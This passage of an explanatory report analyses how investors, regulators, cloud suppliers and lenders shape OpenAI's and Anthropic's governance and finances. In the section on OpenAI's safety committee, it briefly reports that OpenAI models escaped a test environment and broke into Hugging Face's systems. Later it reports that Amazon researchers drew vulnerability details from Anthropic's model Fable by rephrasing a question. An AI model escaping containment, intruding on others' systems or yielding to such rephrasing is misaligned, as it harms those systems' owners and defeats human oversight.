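The deadline also helped others who wanted something from OpenAI. Microsoft held contractual claims on OpenAI's future profits, which OpenAI could hardly replace with shares unless Microsoft agreed. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court. All three knew from a public announcement that OpenAI needed to finish restructuring within months. SoftBank presumably did not intend to strengthen two regulators, but making a payment depend on someone else's consent tends to let that party demand more in return.

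SoftBank required OpenAI to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company's owners get paid. Under OpenAI's old arrangement, investors' returns were capped and the nonprofit received what was left. SoftBank wanted ordinary shares in place of capped claims. Its published condition did not require OpenAI to take control away from the nonprofit, which allowed a settlement that gave investors ordinary shares and kept the nonprofit in control, as regulators wanted.

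OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which raised its holding to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### What Delaware and California obtained

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to serve. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was humanity's legal representative in the restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state.

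Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the two attorneys general objected, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general and OpenAI then negotiated the details for several more months. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company had made several changes because of these talks.

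California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement contain much the same terms. These are the ones that bear on control and safety:

- **Directors:** the nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and can remove them.
- **Safety decisions:** on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
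- **Stopping a release:** a safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- **Separate directors:** the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year at least one other director had to serve on the nonprofit's board only.
- **Changes:** the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to alter its mission, sell major assets or issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. California must have 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control.

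California also obtained annual public reports on progress towards the mission, regular meetings with senior managers, and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

Both documents call the nonprofit's power to appoint directors "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders might also have a right to remove directors.

This table shows the holdings after the restructuring. It combines Taylor's figure for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the percentages in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) and the Microsoft figures in People Matters. The last row is the remainder.

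| Holder | Share of the company | Value in October 2025 | Power over the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | $130 billion | appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | cannot appoint directors |
| Employees and other investors, including SoftBank | about 47% | about $235 billion | cannot appoint directors |

The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation. The Foundation's power over appointments comes from a class of stock called Class N. Anthropic's Class N stock, by contrast, has almost no votes.

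Microsoft benefited from the exchange. According to Nadella's testimony, the restructuring removed the cap on its returns and gave it rights to technology developed after AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until someone verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. It also reports that Microsoft gave up any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware and its position as exclusive cloud supplier, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, nearly twice what Microsoft's whole stake was worth.

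### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, though it also supports his point, since the board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out for even a week.

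Some evidence of how the new arrangement works comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. It had caused other delays by requesting more information, and he said the company had not resisted. The source is Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance by lawyers at two groups that had criticised the restructuring. The lawyers judged that OpenAI had met or probably met most of the terms they could check.

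The lawyers' main worry is independence. Ten months after the restructuring, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the deadline for adding a second was approaching in late October. The two new directors OpenAI appointed in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the lawyers found no sign that it had its own staff.

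They also ask what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The staff resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, three days after agents had crashed an internal server. OpenAI is supposed to make decisions like these based on its mission alone. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether money influenced them, or whether the committee had a chance to intervene.

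The committee has power over releases and has used it, but the incident began with a model OpenAI had not released. A committee that meets occasionally and depends on the company for information will find it much harder to supervise training and testing.

### Musk's attempt to enforce his terms

Musk sued in August 2024, arguing that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, nearly 4,000 times what he had donated. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit while the case went on. She called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to use them for their stated purpose, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

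Her January 2026 order went further in Musk's favour. OpenAI had argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given much of the money through intermediary funds that legally owned it. She rejected both arguments and sent the case to trial. As a result, other donors in California who attach clear terms to a gift may be able to sue over them years later.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing OpenAI. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because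 the time limit was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

A donor who wants lasting influence would do better to put the conditions in a signed agreement and spread the payments over several years, roughly as SoftBank did.

### Losses and later rounds

With the new structure in place, OpenAI raised more money on easier terms. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in three equal payments, due in April, July and October. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions" and no demand about OpenAI's structure. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Since investors valued it at $852 billion at the end of March, the whole round must have brought in about $122 billion. Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia supplied most of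 the money beyond SoftBank's $30 billion. Gulf investors have also put money into OpenAI.

By November OpenAI was raising funds again, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

It needs the money because it still spends far more than it earns.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
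| 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $21 billion | spending minus revenue |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | before adjustments |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | adjusted |
| July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | adjusted |

The figures for the second and third quarters come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which relays reports by The Wall Street Journal and others. OpenAI lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, so it is getting closer to covering its costs even as its total loss grows. But the adjusted loss leaves out shares given to employees, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Including them brings the third-quarter loss to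 $13.5 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was about $0.6 billion.

Large losses normally give investors leverage over a company, but how much depends on how soon it will run out of cash. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, much less than its operating loss, and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. At that pace, the reserve would last nearly five years. If OpenAI instead used cash at the rate of its full adjusted loss in the third quarter, the reserve would last about twenty months. The actual figure is probably between the two, and in either case OpenAI could turn down an investor whose terms it disliked and wait for another.

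That freedom depends on investors still expecting growth. OpenAI's second-quarter results disappointed some shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Over the following months, the company cut its prices sharply and put more effort into AI agents, and revenue rose by almost 50%. OpenAI had just fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, so it would have had the same reasons to make these changes without shareholder pressure, though shareholders no doubt approved. If growth stalls for several quarters while losses stay near $10 billion, investors could again insist on conditions like those of 2024 and 2025.

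SoftBank has the most at stake of any investor, so a threat to withhold money would be hard to believe. It has committed $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $111 billion at the March valuation. If SoftBank had refused to make one of its $10 billion payments in 2026, and the news had cut OpenAI's value by 10%, it would have lost $11 billion on the shares it held or had agreed to buy, more than the payment it withheld. SoftBank also borrowed the full $10 billion for its July payment (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). In September it decided to repay early the $25.9 billion still outstanding on its bridge loans (SoftBank Group, *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans*, 2026). Borrowing this much gives SoftBank good reason to keep the value of its largest investments high.

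The stock-market listing that OpenAI expects in 2027 would change who has influence. Employees and early investors could sell at any time, and a falling share price would make it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money or pay its staff in shares. The Not For Private Gain lawyers want OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's control over the board, and the safety committee's contractual rights, will survive the listing. New investors will also care whether they do, but may not want the same outcome as the lawyers.

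### Did any funder ask for more safety?

None of the funders is known to have demanded more safety. Musk asked OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and, by his own later account, to share its technology openly. The founders had agreed in 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement", but Musk didn't make it a condition of his funding. Microsoft bargained for computing contracts, technology and a share of the profits. SoftBank's published condition was about who gets paid in what order.

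The trial made public many of Microsoft's terms and internal messages, and the ones reported there deal with access to the technology and its commercial use. But investment contracts are mostly private, and a funder may have raised safety in conversation or in a clause that never came out in court. An investor with $60 billion in one company also has a reason to fear a disaster.

In November 2023 the funders' interests conflicted with the board's decision to dismiss Altman, which it had made partly on safety grounds. The directors had other complaints about him and explained themselves badly, so it would be unfair to say that Microsoft and the staff overruled a safety decision. Even so, any new director who considers dismissing a chief executive over safety knows that Altman was reinstated and that most of the directors who dismissed him left the board.

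The safety terms came from the two attorneys general, who could have challenged the restructuring in court and whom OpenAI couldn't replace. One of those terms bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. If directors follow it, an investor can't get a model released sooner by arguing that the release would help the share price. An investor who wants a release delayed to protect its stake would have to persuade the directors that the mission requires the delay.

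## The cloud companies that supply, fund and resell Anthropic

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a commission, use Claude themselves, and make AI products that compete with it. These roles give each of them more ways to put pressure on Anthropic than an ordinary payer has, though most forms of pressure would also cost the cloud company money.

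### What each company puts in and gets back

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). It put $8 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and $10 billion into non-voting shares in the second quarter of 2026. A further $15 billion was still available to Anthropic from Amazon. Google's parent, Alphabet, has committed up to $40 billion (Liyanage, *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic’s IPO*, 2026). Microsoft promised up to $5 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed at the same time to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (*Anthropic IPO Preview*).

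Anthropic has promised to spend far more with these companies than they have promised to invest in it. The minimums and yearly averages below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the last row comes from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment in Anthropic | $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more | up to $40 billion | up to $5 billion |
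| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Contract period | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $11.0 billion | $16.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Yearly average as a share of the supplier's revenue | 1.5% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaks it, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

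Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Large firms already have accounts with these companies and can add Claude to their existing bills. In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of these sales, or 16 cents per dollar, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. At the same rate, the cloud companies would have earned about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026.

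Amazon and Google also collect the money from those customers and pass it on. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, with 60% of it due through the two companies. Both can see what Anthropic charges, which is useful to them as competitors.

### Following one dollar

Suppose Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends it renting Amazon's computers. Amazon then records $1 of cloud revenue that came from its own money, and it still owns the shares.

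Anthropic then uses the computers to serve customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its computing and infrastructure cost 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, so it made about $1.72 in sales for each $1 it spent on computing. If all those sales went through Amazon's marketplace at the 2025 commission, Amazon would keep about 28 cents and Anthropic would receive $1.44, which it could spend on more computing. The $1.72 is evidence of real demand because it comes from customers, unlike Amazon's first dollar of cloud revenue.

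Investors covered much of Anthropic's costs in 2025, when it had $4.6 billion of revenue and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the operating loss was only 3% of revenue, so customers were covering nearly all of the costs. The cloud companies' purchases of Claude cannot explain the growth in revenue. Even if Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all among Anthropic's five largest customers, together they supplied less than a quarter of its revenue.

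The evidence about the future is weaker. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's $110 billion promise makes up about 19% of the contracted future revenue that Amazon's cloud business reports. Amazon's investors may read that as a sign of demand for computing, but the revenue depends on Anthropic's customers, most of whom can leave at short notice. Anthropic also affects Amazon's profits. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in one quarter to its stake in Anthropic. That profit came mostly from a rise in the value of the shares and notes, which could fall again.

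### Why the published totals differ

In the autumn of 2026, journalists published at least six different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. The totals differed mainly because the October prospectus left the figure blank, as Rijo notes, so people added up different sets of contracts themselves.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | 29 September | commitments in a leaked draft of the prospectus |
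| at least $475 billion | 26 October | cloud contracts |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of deals, plus an estimate for later capacity |
| $637 billion | 26 October | an investor's figure, without a breakdown |
| up to $750 billion | 26 October | cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
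| $900.9 billion | 10 November | the same, updated |

The first figure is from Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, and the range is from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Herrera and Kahn give both the $475 billion and the $750 billion. At least $389.9 billion of the $475 billion was for four suppliers, and their individual contracts add up to exactly that amount: $114.5 billion for Google (its minimum in October), $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The rest was for smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda.

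Two further items probably account for the difference between $475 billion and $750 billion. Anthropic had agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent for data centres of its own, and it estimated that extra Google computing between 2028 and 2031 would cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding the rent and the top of that estimate to $475 billion gives $750.2 billion.

The $637 billion figure comes from Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures, whom Fried quotes. Given its size, it must cover more than the cloud contracts but not everything in the $750 billion.

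Anthropic's November total is larger than the October sum of $750 billion, even though it excludes some of what that sum counted. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), it leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments under agreements without a fixed value, which seem to include the extra Google computing. Without that computing, the October sum would have been about $600 billion, almost $300 billion less than Anthropic's total. A bigger Google contract explains only $6.8 billion of the difference. Anthropic also signed other deals in October, and people adding up the contracts in the prospectus would have missed some suppliers, such as Akamai, which has a contract worth about $11.6 billion but is not named there. The published accounts do not explain the rest.

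Anthropic may never have to pay the full $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of it is in contracts that someone has a right to end or that depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can borrow enough to build. That leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments.

### SpaceX as a supplier

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting computers from SpaceX, whose owner, Elon Musk, also controls a competing AI model, Grok. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But SpaceX had idle computers shortly before its share sale, and Anthropic badly needed more. Musk was also suing OpenAI, and the deal helped one of its competitors.

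The first version of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX cost it $1.25 billion a month. After several extensions, the payments could reach $3.1 billion a month and total $120.5 billion through 2029. At that monthly rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined, which average $34 billion a year.

Either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Musk described the original agreement as a 180-day lease followed by this right to cancel, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computers back (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). Anthropic can therefore count on only three months of supply at a time, worth $9.3 billion at the highest monthly rate, but this is also the easiest of its large commitments to end.

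In posts that Willison quotes, Musk also wrote that he had agreed to the lease only after spending time with senior people at Anthropic to find out how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. He added that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release contained no such clause, and Fortune (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the contract does. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

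SpaceX hardly needs such a clause, since it can cancel for any reason. Canceling would be expensive for both companies. Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of the Anthropic deals at 63% of SpaceX's revenue, a far larger share than for any of the big cloud companies. SpaceX could probably rent the computers to somebody else while they are scarce, but few other customers could use that many. A threat to cancel would be most believable if SpaceX wanted the computers for Grok, and in that case Anthropic could do little to prevent the cancellation by behaving well.

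### The rights in these deals

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It describes deals that gave the cloud companies shareholdings, rights to a share of revenue, and varying rights to be consulted and to limit the AI companies' work with competitors. The deals also required the AI companies to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for an AI company to switch suppliers, and could give cloud companies sensitive information about its technology and business.

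Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Google and Amazon had enough influence over Anthropic for merger law to apply. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. It had closed its Amazon inquiry two months earlier without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the law to cover. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but not control. These decisions came before the contracts of 2026, which tie Anthropic to its suppliers for much larger sums.

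Amazon and Google cannot outvote Anthropic's managers, because their shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic has also capped Amazon's holding at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. The later prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), gives Amazon a larger share than its cap allows, so the caps and the prospectus must count holdings differently.

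The known conditions on the cloud companies' funding are commercial. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon's April 2026 agreement offered $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic reached certain milestones. If Anthropic slowed its sales to deal with a safety problem, it could lose some of Google's funding just as its own revenue fell short.

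### Could a supplier make demands?

A cloud supplier could ask Anthropic for much more than it is known to have asked for. It could demand safety test results or prompt notice of incidents, as a worried business customer might. It could also ask for lower prices on its marketplace, earlier access to new models, or a promise to use the supplier's chips. Computing was so scarce in 2026 that suddenly losing Google's or Amazon's computers would have seriously damaged Anthropic.

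Anthropic has spent years on software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This lets it shift some work away from an unfriendly supplier, but only if computers are available elsewhere. It is also starting to rent data centres through partners who find the land and power, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. These data centres will reduce its dependence on competitors, though Google and Amazon are still among its largest sources of potential financing.

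Cutting Anthropic off would badly hurt Amazon, which valued its stake in the company at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026. If a dispute reduced that value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments to it. Microsoft has a much smaller stake, so its threats would be easier to believe, but it also has the smallest of the three contracts.

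A supplier can harm Anthropic without threatening it. The prospectus warns that the cloud companies may "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. If Google delivered chips to its own researchers first, Anthropic would get its capacity later, and might struggle to tell deliberate favouritism from an ordinary construction delay. A supplier seems more likely to do this than to issue an ultimatum. Favouring its own researchers would help the supplier compete and would have no obvious connection to safety.

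### Amazon's report on Fable

The closest a supplier has come to pressing Anthropic on safety was in June 2026. According to media reports that Roytburg summarises, Amazon's researchers tested Anthropic's new model Fable after its release and got it to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 12 June Anthropic announced it was taking both models offline.

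Some reports suggest that Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, which is consistent with sincere concern. Amazon also had a lot to lose as an investor. But it sells competing models, and Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that Amazon is behind in the race to build the best models and would not be hurt much if the leader had a setback.

The danger was also in dispute. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter saying that any model able to write secure code would have this ability.

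In these reports, Amazon tested a model that had already been released, and did not threaten to withhold computers or money. A company with no stake in Anthropic could therefore have made the same discovery, though the White House might have given it less attention. The government used its legal power to take the models offline within days. A threat over the computing contract would have been slower and would have hurt Amazon more.

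### How minimum payments push for growth

The contracts influence Anthropic even if no supplier asks for anything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The first year's payments are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion), though Anthropic could also use its savings.

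The remaining $380.9 billion falls due over the next three and a quarter years, an average of $117 billion a year. If computing continues to cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion a year in revenue to cover these payments, three times its third-quarter rate. It could manage with less revenue by accepting thinner margins, raising more capital or canceling the contracts that allow cancellation. Anthropic says, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

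This makes caution more expensive. Suppose Anthropic wanted to hold back a new model for three months while it investigated a dangerous behaviour. Its older models would keep earning money, and its researchers could use the idle computers for safety tests. But it would still owe an average of nearly $18 billion for the quarter, and some customers would move to a competitor's newer model. The payments would also be due in an industry-wide slowdown, unless the contracts allow for one.

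Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to order computing years before it knows what revenue the computing will bring. It loses customers if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said the company planned for an outcome near the bottom tenth of what it thought possible. That is a sensible way to avoid bankruptcy, but it does not show how much revenue Anthropic could give up for safety after signing several hundred billion dollars more in contracts.

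The question may soon become practical, because Anthropic says in the November amendment Rijo describes that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Reaching that threshold would trigger further precautions just as the largest bills begin to arrive.

### Lenders

Lenders indirectly affect how much computing Anthropic gets, because many of its suppliers must borrow to buy chips and build data centres. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic has warned that if loans become scarce or more expensive, suppliers may deliver capacity late, only in part or not at all.

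A bank that finances a data centre wants to know who will pay for it over the life of the loan. If the supplier is small, almost all of the money may come from Anthropic. The yearly value of Anthropic's contract with Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so a lender to Nscale is in effect relying on Anthropic to pay its bills. Lenders therefore have a strong reason to prefer contracts with minimum payments that Anthropic cannot cancel, which add to the pressure on Anthropic to grow. A contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, such as SpaceX's, is much weaker security for a loan.

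The clearest published loan terms come from Broadcom, which designs chips and can lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent them. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. This keeps Anthropic's early bills low but makes it more dependent on later growth to repay the debt.

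None of the reported terms concerns safety. A lender could require a borrower to report serious incidents or to rent only to companies that pass outside tests. It would have some financial reason to do so, because the June order on Fable showed that a government can halt an AI company's sales overnight, and a company without sales may stop paying rent. But a lender has the most power before it signs a loan or when the loan comes up for renewal. Data-centre loans usually run for years, so they come up for renewal less often than the short-term loans that banks declined to renew for South Africa in 1985.

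Shares tied to AI fell sharply in November 2026, but there is little public evidence that lenders changed their terms in response. Most such loans are private, so a change could easily go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's access to money did not visibly shrink. Its total commitments rose by $5.5 billion between the filings of 2 and 10 November, and it sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

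If lenders become more cautious, the smaller suppliers will probably be affected first, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction from profits. Some of Anthropic's conditional contracts would then lapse, reducing both the computing it receives and the payments it owes.

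## Sovereign funds from the Gulf and Singapore

Between September 2025 and May 2026, state-owned investors from the Gulf and Singapore joined at least five large funding rounds at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Most of their stakes appear to be small, and there is no public evidence that any of them used its shares to change what a company does. But Anthropic had already changed its policy to get Gulf money, without any known demand from a Gulf fund.

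### Who invested in what

MGX, the most active of these investors, is a technology investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the emirate's national security and intelligence chief, chairs both MGX and G42. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign fund, and HUMAIN is a state-owned Saudi AI company. Singapore has two state investors, GIC and Temasek.

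The table combines announcements by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI, xAI (2026) and GIC (2026) with press reports.

| Funding round | Total raised | State investors that led or co-led | Other state investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | none | GIC, QIA |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | no leader named | HUMAIN, MGX, QIA |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC (leader), MGX (co-leader) | QIA, Temasek |
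| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX (co-leader) | Temasek |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | GIC (co-leader) | MGX, Temasek |
| Anthropic share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion | none | MGX |

The investor that leads a round usually negotiates the price and terms, which the others then accept. GIC and Coatue, an American investment firm, led Anthropic's February round, and MGX was one of five co-leaders. According to The National (2026), four American firms led the May round, and GIC was one of six co-leaders. In a group that large, a co-leader may have had little say over the terms.

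HUMAIN's investment in xAI, $3 billion according to Sacra, is the only individual amount in the table that is public. If HUMAIN spent all of it on shares at xAI's $230 billion valuation, it got about 1.3% of the company. A month later, SpaceX took over xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which would have reduced HUMAIN's stake to about 0.26% of the combined company.

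The other stakes have to be estimated. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reports that MGX and several other investors were together supplying about $10 billion of OpenAI's round. Even if MGX had paid all of that, it would have bought only 1.2% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. Its total stake could be larger, because it had invested in OpenAI several times before.

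MGX told Bloomberg News that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the end of their first day of trading (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Anthropic was then worth just under $1.8 trillion, counting shares that staff and others could still claim (CNA, 2026, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*). The gain alone equals about 1.1% of that value.

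The value of MGX's whole stake is its gain plus what it paid. If MGX had bought everything at February's valuation of $380 billion, it would have paid about $5 billion for shares now worth $25 billion, or 1.4% of Anthropic. At May's valuation of $965 billion, it would have paid about $23 billion for shares now worth $43 billion, or 2.4%. Both estimates ignore the new shares Anthropic has issued since. The lower estimate is probably closer, because $23 billion would have been more than a third of the May round, which MGX did not lead. But MGX also bought an unknown number of shares in November, which would add to its stake without adding much to its gain.

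CNA calls GIC one of Anthropic's largest investors, so GIC may own more of the company than MGX does. The sizes of the GIC, Temasek and QIA stakes are not public. No sovereign fund is publicly known to hold a board seat or special voting rights at any of the three companies, though private agreements could grant either.

### Anthropic's change of position

In March 2024 FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling the 8% of Anthropic that it had bought for $500 million in 2021. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons, according to a CNBC report that cited unnamed sources and was relayed by The Block.

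However, Anthropic had not ruled out other sovereign funds such as Mubadala, according to Cryptonewz (2024), and the shares carried no votes. When FTX sold about two thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, the largest buyer was a group aligned with Mubadala, BTW Media reported. Anthropic therefore reportedly objected to Saudi Arabia but had no general rule against Gulf governments. Refusing Saudi Arabia also cost Anthropic very little, because the money went to FTX's estate whoever bought the shares.

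In July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic staff in a Slack memo, which WIRED obtained, that the company would approach Emirati and Qatari investors. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote.

QIA (2025) announced on 2 September that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion round. It did not disclose its stake (bne IntelliNews, *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F*, 2025). Five months later, MGX co-led the next round. Anthropic has not named a Saudi fund among the main investors in either of its 2026 private rounds, so it may still be refusing Saudi money.

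### The memo's arguments

Amodei argued for taking the money mainly because so much was available. He put the capital in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that without it, staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Anthropic was still relying on investors to cover much of its costs that year. His argument assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, which many of its staff believe but its critics do not.

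He also argued that Anthropic could not solve the problem alone. Other AI companies were already forming partnerships in the Gulf, and he wrote that "having failed to prevent that dynamic at the collective level", Anthropic was stuck with it. If it refused the money, the Gulf funds could invest in its competitors instead. This is a reasonable description of Anthropic's position, but every other AI company can make the same argument, and each one that takes the money strengthens it for the rest.

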